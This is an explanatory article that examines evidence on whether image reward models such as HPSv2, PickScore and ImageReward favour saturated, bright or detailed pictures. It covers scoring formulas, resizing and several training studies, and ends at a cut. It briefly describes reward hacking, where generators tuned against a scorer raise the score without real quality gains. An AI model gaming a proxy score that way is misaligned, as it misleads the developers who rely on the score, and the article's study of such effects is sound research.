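# Do image reward models favour saturated, high-contrast and highly detailed images?

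## What is an image reward model, and how are colour, contrast and detail measured?

An image reward model, or scorer for short, is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt used to make it, and returns one number. This number estimates how much people would prefer the image to others made for the same prompt. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written prompt into a picture, produce far more pictures than developers can pay people to judge. Developers therefore use scorers instead to rank generators, choose pictures to train on, or train a generator directly by adjusting it until its pictures score higher.

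If a scorer gives higher scores for strong colour or crisp texture regardless of the prompt, that bonus affects all of these uses. Measuring the bonus, and testing whether people would give it too, involves low-level statistics. These are quantities, such as average saturation, that a program can compute from the pixels without knowing what the picture shows.

### From human choices to a score

Most scorers learn from comparisons. A person looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one. The network gives the two images scores r1 and r2, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the difference into a probability:

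P(image 1 preferred to image 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

If image 1 scores one point higher than image 2, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose image 1 and 1.31 when they chose image 2. The gradient used to adjust the network's weights is proportional to 1 − P, so the weights change most for pairs the network confidently gets wrong and hardly at all for pairs it already gets right.

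The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a half-point difference from one scorer may not mean the same as a half-point difference from another. Because both images in a pair share a prompt, the loss also does little to determine how a picture of a castle should score against a picture of a cat.

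The formula shows when a scorer exaggerates a preference. Suppose two images differ only in saturation, and 55% of people choose the more saturated one. The loss is lowest when that image leads by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. A scorer that gives it a lead of a full point overstates the preference, predicting that 73% of people will choose it. Real training pairs, however, rarely differ in only one respect, and the data record which image people chose but not why. If the better generator in a dataset also produces stronger colours, people may choose its images for their well-drawn hands while the network learns to reward the colour.

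Training methods vary slightly. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits annotators' rankings of four to nine images per prompt into as many as 36 pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) allows ties, for which the target probability is 0.5, and uses a two-way softmax that is algebraically the same as the sigmoid above. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) has the network output a mean and a spread for each score, then averages the probability over the two images' score distributions to reduce the harm from doubtful labels. This raised agreement with human choices from 76.3% to 76.9% on the *HPSv3* test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on the *Pick-a-Pic* test pairs.

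### Five scorers

Three of the five scorers that recur in the research build on CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images to match pictures with text.

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a small network on top of CLIP-L. It is an aesthetic predictor in the narrow sense because it never receives the prompt. It was trained on ratings that people gave to individual images (photographs, generated images and logos), not on choices between pairs of images.

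Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP-H, a larger version of CLIP, on 583,747 judgements by users of a web app who were generating pictures from their own prompts. PickScore converts the prompt and the image into vectors, then multiplies their inner product by a learned constant to get the score.

HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model that takes the prompt as an input. Its dataset, HPDv2, contains 798,000 annotator choices, and Ma and colleagues note that its images come from generators no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0.

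ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network for pictures and text. It combines prompt and image features inside the network, and a final layer then produces the score. Xu and colleagues trained and tested it on 136,892 pairs of images from 8,878 prompts. Annotators first rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt.

HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, and takes the prompt text and the image as input. Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.17 million comparisons by their main count, though their training section gives 1.5 million. The comparisons include real photographs and images from 16 generators.

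None of these reward models can be much more consistent than the people whose choices it learned from, and people often disagree. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and that ImageReward matched the human choice in 65.1% of the pairs in its test set. Kirstain and colleagues report 70.5% for PickScore and 68.0% for human experts. Their scoring gives half points for ties, and random guessing gets 56.8%. The experts did not know what the original user had in mind, so the comparison favours PickScore.

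How well appearance alone predicts human choices depends heavily on the dataset. Ma and colleagues report that the LAION predictor, which does not take the prompt as input, matched 76.8% of the human choices in the HPDv2 test set, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. On the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, it scored 56.8%, no better than chance. General visual appeal is therefore more useful to a scorer trained on HPDv2 than to one trained on Pick-a-Pic, though that appeal need not come from colour or sharpness.

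Training data can also pass a preference from one scorer to another. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over photographs from the internet and kept the top tenth in each category, 57,759 in all, as examples of high quality. If that predictor favours vivid photographs, HPSv3 learned from a sample skewed towards them. They also trained only on those annotator-compared pairs with agreement above 95%. The training data therefore mostly lacks pairs that split annotators almost evenly, which would have shown when a preference was mild. The pairs of Kirstain and colleagues are complicated by differences in guidance scale, a setting for how strongly a generator follows its prompt that tends to oversaturate colours when high.

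A recent successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), keeps the pairwise loss but changes the data. Its annotators judged aesthetics separately from faithfulness to the prompt. They compared pictures from a single generator, Qwen-Image, because, according to the paper, pairs with a large gap in generator quality may encourage reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it should measure. Using one generator also removes much of the confounding between strong colours and generator quality. However, the data cleaning favours HPSv3's existing preferences, because a program discarded any human judgement that both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with. This reduced the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. Some of the discarded judgements were surely errors, but others may have come from people whose taste differed from HPSv3's.

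### What reaches the network

No scorer in this group processes a large image at full size. ImageReward and the CLIP networks behind the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 take an input of 224 by 224 pixels. HPSv3 takes a larger input, which Ma and colleagues give as 448 by 448 pixels with the original proportions preserved. In practice, this means the area is fixed at 200,704 pixels (448 squared) while the side lengths vary.

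Shrinking a 1024-pixel square image to 224 pixels reduces each side by a factor of 4.57. A repeating pattern of light and dark needs at least two pixels per cycle, and two pixels of the smaller image cover 9.1 pixels of the original, so any pattern with a period under about nine original pixels is lost. Skin pores, single hairs and distant grass often fall below that limit. Good resizing software averages them into a flat tone, and careless resizing turns them into false, coarser patterns. HPSv3 reduces the same image by a factor of 2.29, so its limit is about 4.6 pixels.

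However, averaging neighbouring pixels barely changes their mean colour, so a scorer's input keeps nearly all the information about saturation and overall brightness but only part of the information about fine texture.

Pictures that are not square bring in framing as well. The OpenCLIP documentation page *image preprocessing* gives the default for most CLIP models: shrink the shorter edge to the target size, then cut out the central square. A third-party script for HPSv2, *hpsv2_scorer.py*, shrinks the longer side instead and pads the rest. Consider a picture 1024 pixels wide and 576 high:

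| Method | Picture after resizing | Share of the scene kept | Shortest surviving period, in original pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter edge to 224, then central crop | 398 × 224, cropped to 224 × 224 | 56% | 5.1 |
| Longer edge to 224, then padding | 224 × 126, padded to 224 × 224 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Fixed area, as in HPSv3 | about 597 × 336 | 100% | 3.4 |

The central crop removes a subject near the left or right edge, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to taste. The padded version keeps the subject but loses more texture. Two scorers may therefore rate a wide picture differently just because they were given different versions of it.

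### Measuring colour, contrast and detail

Saturation is how far a colour is from a grey of the same brightness. The usual measure comes from the HSV colour system (hue, saturation, value), and for a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B from 0 to 255 it is

S = (max(R, G, B) − min(R, G, B)) / max(R, G, B)

with S = 0 for black. The dull red (200, 100, 100) has a saturation of 100/200 = 0.50. The stronger red (220, 60, 60) has 160/220 = 0.73. A picture's saturation is normally the mean over its pixels. The measure misbehaves in the dark: (40, 20, 20) also has a saturation of 0.50, although most people would call it nearly black, so shadows can raise the mean of a picture that looks drab.

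Colourfulness adds the variety of colours to their strength. The measure by David Hasler and Sabine Süsstrunk takes two differences for each pixel, rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B, and combines their means μ and standard deviations σ over the whole picture:

M = √(σ(rg)² + σ(yb)²) + 0.3 × √(μ(rg)² + μ(yb)²)

An image filled with the single RGB colour (200, 100, 100) has a colourfulness M of about 34. Changing half of it to green (100, 200, 100) raises M to 115, while the mean HSV saturation stays at 0.50. A study that finds an effect of colourfulness has therefore not necessarily found an effect of saturation.

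For brightness and contrast, one first reduces each pixel to a single value that allows for the eye's greater sensitivity to green:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Brightness is the mean of Y over the picture. Root-mean-square contrast is the standard deviation of Y:

C = √( (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ − mean Y)² )

where N is the number of pixels. The formula ignores where the pixels are. A picture split into a black half and a white half has the same contrast as a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, yet after resizing the first keeps its contrast and the second becomes grey.

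Sharpness is how abruptly brightness changes at edges. A common measure compares each pixel with its four neighbours through the Laplacian,

L(x, y) = Y(x+1, y) + Y(x−1, y) + Y(x, y+1) + Y(x, y−1) − 4Y(x, y)

and takes the variance of L over the picture. Smooth areas give values near zero, while edges, texture and noise all give large ones. The variance leans heavily towards the finest patterns: regular stripes with a period of 4 pixels count about 170 times as much as stripes of the same strength with a period of 16. In a 1024-pixel square, resizing for any of the five scorers removes the 4-pixel stripes and keeps the 16-pixel ones. Sharpness measured on the full-size file may thus describe mostly what the scorer never receives, and it makes more sense to measure after the resize.

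Detail is the least precise of these terms. It can mean fine texture (brightness variation over a few pixels) or content richness (the number of objects and scene elements). Compressed file size, in bytes per pixel at a fixed image size and JPEG quality, is an easily computed proxy for detail, because smooth or predictable areas take fewer bytes to store. But file size alone can't be used to distinguish texture from content, since a photograph of a crowded market and a grainy photograph of a blank wall can both produce large files.

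The measures are also not independent. Doubling every pixel's distance from the mean brightness doubles the contrast and quadruples the variance of the Laplacian without making any edge narrower. In the example of the two reds, the change from (200, 100, 100) to (220, 60, 60) darkens the picture if brightness is defined as Y, which falls from 130 to 108, but lightens it if brightness is defined as the "value" in HSV, which rises from 200 to 220.

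### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest way to check whether scores depend on saturation is to score many pictures, measure their saturation, and compute the correlation. This shows whether high-scoring pictures tend to be more saturated, which matters to anyone who filters a dataset by score. It doesn't show that saturation causes the higher scores, because more saturated pictures may also differ in other ways. Sunsets are more saturated than office corridors, for example, and newer generators may differ from older ones in both colour and anatomy. Comparing only pictures for the same prompt removes part of this problem, and comparing only pictures from the same generator removes more. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a dependence, because scores may rise with saturation up to a point and then fall.

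Editing a picture gives stronger evidence of cause. A researcher raises the picture's saturation by a set amount, keeps the prompt the same and scores it again, so any change in the score comes from the edit. If the scorer uses the Bradley-Terry loss, the sigmoid of that change predicts the share of people who should prefer the edited version, and researchers can test the prediction by showing people both versions. Without this human comparison, a rise in score shows that the scorer is sensitive to saturation, but not whether it exaggerates people's preference. The edit must also change only the intended property, which is difficult, as the two reds show. A heavy edit can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score then means little. Tests of fine texture are also complicated by resizing. If blurring a picture leaves its score unchanged, the blur may have removed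 only detail that the resize would have removed anyway.

A researcher can also train a generator to raise the score and examine the pictures it produces. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, passing the gradient of the score back through the steps that turn noise into a picture. Using the same 45 animal names as prompts, they trained it separately to raise each of three scores, from the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore. The resulting pictures were quite different, and HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic ones.

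Training of this kind searches more thoroughly than any list of edits, so it can expose a weakness that nobody thought to test. But it is poor evidence of how large that weakness is. Clark and colleagues judged the difference in colour by eye, and a trained generator changes colour, texture, composition and style together, so the result does not show which change raised the score. The outcome also depends on the starting generator, the prompts and the length of training. Under the LAION predictor, the pictures improved at first and later collapsed into near-copies of one another. Enough training could produce garish pictures even if the scorer only slightly favours colour among ordinary ones.

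## Do reward models prefer bright, saturated and high-contrast images?

Increasing a photograph's saturation tends to raise its HPSv2 and ImageReward scores. PickScore seems to reward saturation less. The evidence on brightness is weaker because it comes from people or AI models looking at finished pictures, not from measured changes in brightness. There is hardly any evidence on contrast alone.

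### Changing only the saturation

The most direct test appears in an appendix to *Guidance Matters* (2026), a paper on how generator settings affect scores. The researchers took 20 random photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and scored each at different saturation levels with HPSv2 and ImageReward. For each photograph, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between saturation and score. This coefficient depends only on the order of the values, so it is 1 if every increase in saturation raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it.

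With each scorer, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for 14 of the 20 photographs. It was positive but not significant for one photograph with HPSv2 and two with ImageReward. The other five photographs with HPSv2 and four with ImageReward showed "no significant positive correlation", which presumably means that the score stayed flat or fell.

At the 5% significance level used here, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so the dependence is almost certainly real. The sample is too small to show precisely how common it is, and the true share of such photographs could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

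The results are counts and scatter plots, and don't include the average change in score for a given change in saturation. Without that number, the Bradley-Terry formula can't give the share of people HPSv2 predicts would choose the more colourful version, so the test can't show whether HPSv2 exaggerates people's preference for colour.

A positive rank correlation also doesn't mean that the score keeps rising. Suppose a photograph has seven versions, from grey to garish, and the score rises up to the fifth version and then falls. If the versions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 6, 5 by score, with 7 the highest, the correlation is still 0.86, which is significant for seven points. A scorer that penalises washed-out photographs but doesn't reward garish ones could therefore pass this test. Washed-out versions may also score lower because they match the caption less well, as when the caption is "a red bus"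 and the bus looks grey. Both scorers take the prompt into account.

The way a program changes saturation matters too. One common method moves each colour value away from the grey of the same brightness:

R′ = Y + k(R − Y), and likewise for G and B

With k = 1.5, the dull red (200, 100, 100) becomes (235, 85, 85). Its saturation rises from 0.50 to 0.64, while its brightness Y stays at 130. Y stays the same for every pixel, so the picture's contrast doesn't change either, unless some values fall outside 0–255 and get clipped. Raising the saturation in HSV instead gives (200, 72, 72), which has the same saturation but a brightness of only 110. The written description of the MS-COCO test doesn't specify the method, so some of the effect could come from brightness.

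*Guidance Matters* also compares saturation with score for generated pictures, using 20 prompts and several guidance scales. Saturation had a significant positive correlation with the HPSv2 score for 15 prompts and with the ImageReward score for 12. This is weaker evidence about colour, because a higher guidance scale also makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. Neither saturation test includes PickScore or the LAION predictor, though their scores did not keep rising with guidance scale as the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores did.

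### Inpainting models trained on HPSv2 and PickScore

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared HPSv2 and PickScore by training two inpainting models on their choices. Inpainting models fill in a masked part of a picture to fit the prompt and the surroundings. The two models were BrushNet, which is built on a diffusion generator, and FLUX.1 Fill, which uses a newer design.

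For each prompt and masked picture, the generator produced 16 candidates from different random seeds. A scorer rated all 16, and the best- and worst-scored candidates became a training pair, with no person choosing between them. Yuan and colleagues repeated this with nine scorers. They also built an "Ensemble", which ranks the candidates by each scorer and averages the ranks.

Taking only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates magnifies small tendencies. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 16 are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random candidates. If saturation is also normally distributed and its correlation with score is only 0.2, the highest-scoring candidate will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations more saturated than the lowest-scoring one.

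Yuan and colleagues then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation, which uses this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( −β × [ (E_win − E_win,ref) − (E_lose − E_lose,ref) ] )

E_win and E_lose are the generator's errors in recovering the winning and losing pictures from noisy versions. The terms marked "ref" are the errors of a frozen copy of the original generator. The loss falls when the generator improves on the original more for the winner than for the loser. A larger β keeps the generator closer to the original.

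Once training was done, GPT-4, a general AI model that can read images, rated the results on BrushBench, a set of test pictures. As a check, Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, rated the same three properties. Each cell below gives GPT-4's rating, then Qwen3-VL's.

| Generator | Scorer that chose the pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 / 83.8 | 83.0 / 88.3 | 81.3 / 85.6 |
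| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 / 83.3 | 80.9 / 88.2 | 78.5 / 84.6 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 / 82.6 | 75.0 / 86.5 | 70.6 / 82.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 / 82.8 | 74.5 / 85.8 | 71.0 / 81.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 / 82.5 | 74.1 / 85.6 | 70.5 / 81.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 / 82.5 | 73.5 / 85.5 | 69.8 / 81.4 |

Before rounding, HPSv2 ranks first, the Ensemble second and PickScore third for both generators, both judges and all three properties. However, the gap between HPSv2 and PickScore varies considerably with the generator and judge. For BrushNet, HPSv2 leads by 10.6 points on colour and 5.7 on brightness with GPT-4 as judge, but by only 3.0 and 1.2 with Qwen3-VL. For FLUX.1 Fill, the leads are 1.2 and 0.5 with GPT-4, and 0.3 and 0.2 with Qwen3-VL.

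The FLUX.1 Fill gaps may be mostly noise. When Yuan and colleagues repeated GPT-4's ratings of overall quality on the same test pictures, the standard deviations ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the generator. They don't report standard deviations for the colour and brightness ratings.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 gave high colour ratings to strong colours or to pleasing ones. The instructions for the overall quality rating mention "color harmony", but the paper does not print the instructions for the separate colour and brightness ratings. Yuan and colleagues interpret high colour ratings as meaning vivid colours, which fits their description of the HPSv2-trained BrushNet pictures as unnaturally vivid and too bright. An earlier version of the work, *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion from example pictures alone. Computing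 the mean saturation and brightness of the filled-in areas would be an easy way to check this conclusion.

### Does PickScore prefer muted colours?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that PickScore prefers dim lighting and muted colours, but the table doesn't include ratings for the untrained generators, so we can't tell which way training on PickScore changed their images. If GPT-4 would have given the untrained BrushNet 80 for colour, training on PickScore removed colour, but if it would have given 71, HPSv2 added colour and PickScore barely changed it.

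The paper does include the untrained generators in another comparison, which uses the scorers themselves as judges. These are the average scores for BrushNet on BrushBench:

| Scorer used as judge | Untrained | Trained on HPSv2's choices | Trained on PickScore's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 6.425 | 6.476 | 6.454 |
| ImageReward | 12.717 | 12.890 | 12.893 |
| PickScore | 22.133 | 22.137 | 22.254 |
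| HPSv2 | 27.509 | 27.818 | 27.322 |
| HPSv3 | 5.749 | 5.979 | 5.750 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score. This offers some support for the muted reading, because removing colour from vivid pictures should lower their HPSv2 scores, but a simpler composition might lower them too.

The PickScore row, however, suggests that PickScore doesn't strongly favour muted colours. If it did, the vivid pictures from the HPSv2-trained version should score below those from the untrained one, but the two are practically equal. On EditBench, a second set of test pictures, PickScore gave the HPSv2-trained version 20.725, which is above the untrained version's 20.616 and almost level with the 20.732 of the version trained on PickScore's choices. Better quality in other respects could have made up for a penalty on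 vivid colour, but not a large one.

HPSv3 seems closer to HPSv2. It scored BrushNet clearly higher after training with HPSv2, but almost the same after training with PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, it even scored the HPSv2-trained version above the HPSv3-trained one on both sets of test pictures. The two scorers evidently reward similar things, and colour may be one of them. ImageReward gave the two trained versions of BrushNet almost the same score on BrushBench, despite their very different colour ratings.

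Differences in training may explain part of the colour gap. Yuan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the generator's weights, separately for each scorer. For BrushNet, they chose 0.00001 for HPSv2, 100 times the 0.0000001 they chose for PickScore. They don't say whether the versions that GPT-4 rated for colour used these tuned rates or the common default of 0.0000001. If they used the tuned rates, the HPSv2-trained version could have moved further from the original because it took larger steps. Learning rates can't be the whole explanation, since for FLUX.1 Fill the Ensemble had the highest tuned rate but its colour rating was between the other two.

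PickScore could also favour moderate colour. Yuan and colleagues describe the untrained BrushNet as vivid and the untrained FLUX.1 Fill as plain. After both generators were trained on PickScore's choices, GPT-4 gave them nearly the same colour rating, 70.6 and 69.8. A scorer that rates moderate saturation highest would produce this result by toning down BrushNet and leaving FLUX.1 Fill roughly as it was. The choices PickScore learned from don't suggest a preference for muted pictures either, since GPT-4 rated the chosen and rejected pictures in Pick-a-Pic almost equally for colour.

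The inpainting study is therefore evidence that PickScore rewards vivid colour less than HPSv2 does, but it doesn't establish that PickScore rewards muted colour. Resaturating photographs and scoring them with PickScore, as *Guidance Matters* does with HPSv2 and ImageReward, would help settle the question.

### Red, purple and overexposed pictures

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) make more specific claims about colour in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, which introduces a training method called SRPO. They write that HPSv2 comes to favour red tints, PickScore purple ones, and ImageReward overexposure, meaning areas so bright that they lose detail. They give these as examples of known biases in the paper's introduction, but do not measure hue or exposure to support them.

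In the paper's closest experiment, Shen, Li and colleagues trained three versions of the generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, one at the early, noisiest stages of generation, one at the late stages and one throughout. Annotators then compared the three versions' images for each of 200 prompts and marked the worst one if it looked too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. The version trained only at the late stages was marked most often. But the annotators judged these faults together and were not asked about purple. The claim about overexposure has even less support, because the main experiments don't include a generator trained on ImageReward.

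A reward model could favour both purple and muted colours, because hue and saturation are separate properties. The purple (150, 100, 200) and the greyish purple (150, 140, 160) have the same hue, but their saturations are 0.50 and 0.125. The two claims about PickScore therefore need separate tests. To test for a hue preference, researchers could add a faint red or purple cast to ordinary photographs and score them again. To test for a preference for overexposure, they could brighten pictures in steps and record both the score and the share of pixels close to pure white.

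Another comparison of trained generators only partly supports these claims. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that training on HPSv2 mainly enhanced the tone of the images, training on PickScore distorted their style and colours, and training on ImageReward changed almost nothing. The colour distortion from PickScore could be a shift towards purple, but it could also be a shift towards any other colour. The ImageReward result is hard to reconcile with a strong push towards overexposure, although longer training might have revealed one.

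It is also hard to reconcile with the MS-COCO test, in which ImageReward responded to saturation about as often as HPSv2 did. Both findings can be true, because a rank correlation can be significant even when the score rises only slightly, and such a small rise may not change a generator much.

### Brightness

Outside the inpainting study, the clearest example of a scorer overrating bright images comes from *EditReward* (2025). The paper reports that its own scorer for edited images tended to rate overly bright or saturated ones as high quality. The scorer gave one vivid edit 3.8 out of 4, while human experts gave it 2.0 because it looked oversaturated and implausible.

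This case is useful because it includes both the score and a human judgement, but the developers chose it to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common or how large the problem usually is. They also call the problem "brightness bias", although the experts objected to the saturation. The same confusion may affect the GPT-4 ratings for BrushNet, where brightness and colour rose together.

Not every score used in training pushes generators towards brighter pictures. Shen, Li and colleagues cite DanceGRPO, another training study, for the view that CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, leads to underexposure. In the same passage, they associate HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, with oversaturation.

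None of these studies changes only the brightness of a picture and scores it again. Such a test could easily find that scores peak at medium brightness, since very dark and very bright pictures both lose detail.

### Contrast

None of the studies discussed here changes only an image's contrast and scores it again with a reward model. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but for now there is no good basis for saying that HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward or the LAION predictor favours high contrast.

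The closest work is *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which examines an AI judge of image quality. It plots human and AI quality scores separately against luminance, contrast, saturation, sharpness, colourfulness and entropy (the variety of pixel values), and reports Spearman's correlation and the distance correlation for each. The distance correlation is zero only if two quantities are independent, so it can detect a curve that rises and then falls. For saturation, the pattern differed between images with naturally occurring faults and those with artificially added ones, so a curve from one kind of image may not apply to another.

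This design would suit a study of reward models because it separates contrast from saturation and includes human scores. But the AI judge in *MR-IQA-2* rates image quality and does not predict which picture people will prefer for a prompt, and the results are only correlations.

The results for saturation can't fill this gap, partly because ordinary contrast adjustments change saturation too. A simple contrast control stretches each colour value away from middle grey:

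R′ = 128 + k(R − 128), and likewise for G and B

With k = 1.2, the dull red (200, 100, 100) becomes (214, 94, 94), and its saturation rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If HPSv2 scored the adjusted picture higher, the stronger colour could be the reason.

A cleaner test would stretch only the brightness, around the picture's mean brightness m:

Y′ = m + k(Y − m)

The program would then multiply the R, G and B values of each pixel by Y′/Y. This multiplies the contrast by k but leaves the mean brightness and the HSV saturation unchanged, as long as no value needs clipping. Scoring the picture at several values of k, below and above 1, would show how much the score depends on contrast and whether the score peaks.

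## Do reward models prefer fine detail, or smooth and simple images?

Most scorers rate a sharp picture above a blurred copy. Researchers disagree about whether they also rate a busy picture above a plain one. Yuan and colleagues conclude from their inpainting experiments that HPSv2 favours complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore favours simple ones. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all give detailed pictures unreasonably low scores.

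Part of the disagreement comes from the word "detail", which can mean several things. For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", a generator could draw individual hairs in the fur (fine texture), give the cat a crisper outline (sharpness), or add a bookshelf and a rainy window (content richness). Resizing the image to 224 pixels removes many of the hairs but leaves the bookshelf. The bookshelf could also lower a score that depends on how well the image matches the prompt, since the prompt doesn't mention one, while the hairs are unlikely to lower it.

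### Composition ratings for HPSv2 and PickScore

In Yuan and colleagues' work, GPT-4 rated composition higher for images from a model trained on HPSv2's choices than for images from one trained on PickScore's. This may be evidence about detail, in the sense of content richness, but without the rating instructions we can't tell whether a high score means an intricate picture or a well-arranged one.

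GPT-4's overall ratings give some support to the reading that the composition rating measures how "intricate" an image is, rather than how well it is arranged. The overall ratings combine visual appeal, which includes composition, with structure and match to the prompt. On BrushBench, the HPSv2-trained BrushNet scored higher on composition, but the PickScore-trained one scored higher overall, at 82.7 against 79.9. This would be a little surprising if the composition rating measured good arrangement, though other parts of the overall rating could explain it.

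Yuan and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset. In HPDv2, the chosen pictures averaged 45.2 for composition and the rejected ones 41.6. In Pick-a-Pic, the averages were 46.1 and 45.9. The gap in HPDv2 could explain why HPSv2 learned to reward complex pictures, but the Pick-a-Pic ratings don't explain why PickScore would reward simple ones, since the chosen pictures there also rated slightly higher.

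### Why extra content might lower a score

Ba and colleagues base their case on CLIP, the network from which PickScore and HPSv2 descend. They divide the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the prompt t and the part that the prompt leaves out:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

They then approximate CLIP's similarity score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × I(v) )

Extra content increases I(v), which is in the denominator, so the score falls unless the shared part grows too. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information, and the picture shares 8 of them and adds 8 of its own. The score is 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. If the generator adds another 16 units of scenery, the score drops to 8/√(10 × 32), or 0.45.

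According to Ba and colleagues, better generators first raise the score by matching the prompt more closely, then lower it because the extra information grows faster than the shared information. But under their formula, faster growth in extra information doesn't always lower the score. If shared information rises from 8 to 10 units and extra information from 8 to 15, the score stays at 0.63. It falls only when total information (shared plus extra) grows by a factor larger than the square of the factor by which shared information grows.

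The formula is also a heuristic, because the paper doesn't derive it from how CLIP works. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (v · t) / ( |v| × |t| )

The vector lengths |v| and |t| don't measure information. The cosine divides by both lengths, so a picture of a crowded market doesn't get a lower cosine just because its vector is longer. Extra content lowers the cosine only if it turns the picture's vector away from the prompt's. Mutual information, I(v;t), is also normally an average over many pictures and texts, so the formula needs a further assumption to apply to a single pair.

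A better argument starts from CLIP's training, which rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption among many others. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score for this task is, up to a constant,

log( P(text | picture) / P(text) )

This gives the caption's probability for that picture relative to the caption's probability in general. Suppose "a cat" is the caption for one in ten pictures that show only a cat, but for one in fifty pictures that also show a piano and a window. The busier picture then scores lower by log 5, or about 1.6. Showing the cat's individual hairs would hardly change the caption, so this version predicts a penalty for extra objects but little or none for fine texture.

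Neither version gives much evidence about scorers further trained on people's choices. If people chose the busier pictures, that training could reduce or reverse the penalty. ImageReward doesn't compute a cosine, and the LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so neither need have the penalty in this form.

### Refined prompts against ordinary ones

To test the claim, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 short prompts from a later version of Pick-a-Pic. A small language model added descriptions of style and detail, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed unsuitable additions and made the prompts more coherent. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then generated a picture from each expanded prompt, here called the refined picture. The researchers compared each refined picture with the two pictures that Pick-a-Pic already held for the short prompt, one of which a user had preferred.

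The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer ranked the first picture above the second. HP is the paper's own scorer, which takes only the picture as input.

| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | Refined above chosen | Refined above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
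| LAION predictor | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 |

These figures are evidence against the claim that scorers generally give detailed pictures lower scores. Every scorer in the table rated the refined picture above the chosen one in more than half of pairs, and HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor did so in more than 70%. Of the seven existing scorers in the paper, only one of the two matching scores from BLIP fell below half, at 48.4%.

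The paper counts every failure to prefer the refined picture as an error, but the refined picture ranks first because the researchers built the dataset that way, not because people voted for it. Experts checked 1,000 samples and found that 95% of the pictures met the requirements, but this check did not measure whether people prefer the refined pictures to the chosen ones. ImageReward's 58.0% would be too low if 90% of people preferred the refined picture, and about right if 60% did.

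People often disagree about which image is better, so HP's perfect results also suggest that the test has little to do with human taste. HP could reach 100% by learning to recognise the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which made every refined picture. On the pairs where a user chose, HP agreed with the user 65.0% of the time, far below PickScore and about the same as plain CLIP. Ba and colleagues report that HP beats PickScore by nearly ten points on average, but that advantage comes entirely from the comparisons that nobody judged.

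The paper doesn't report which prompt the scorers received. A test of whether they penalise unrequested content would have to score both pictures against the short prompt. The expanded prompt would give the refined picture an advantage, because the generator made that picture from it. The choice of prompt doesn't affect the LAION predictor's result.

The pictures also came from different generators, so the table doesn't rule out a penalty for detail. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws better hands and faces, a reward model could prefer the refined picture even if it penalises detail.

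### The same generator with both prompts

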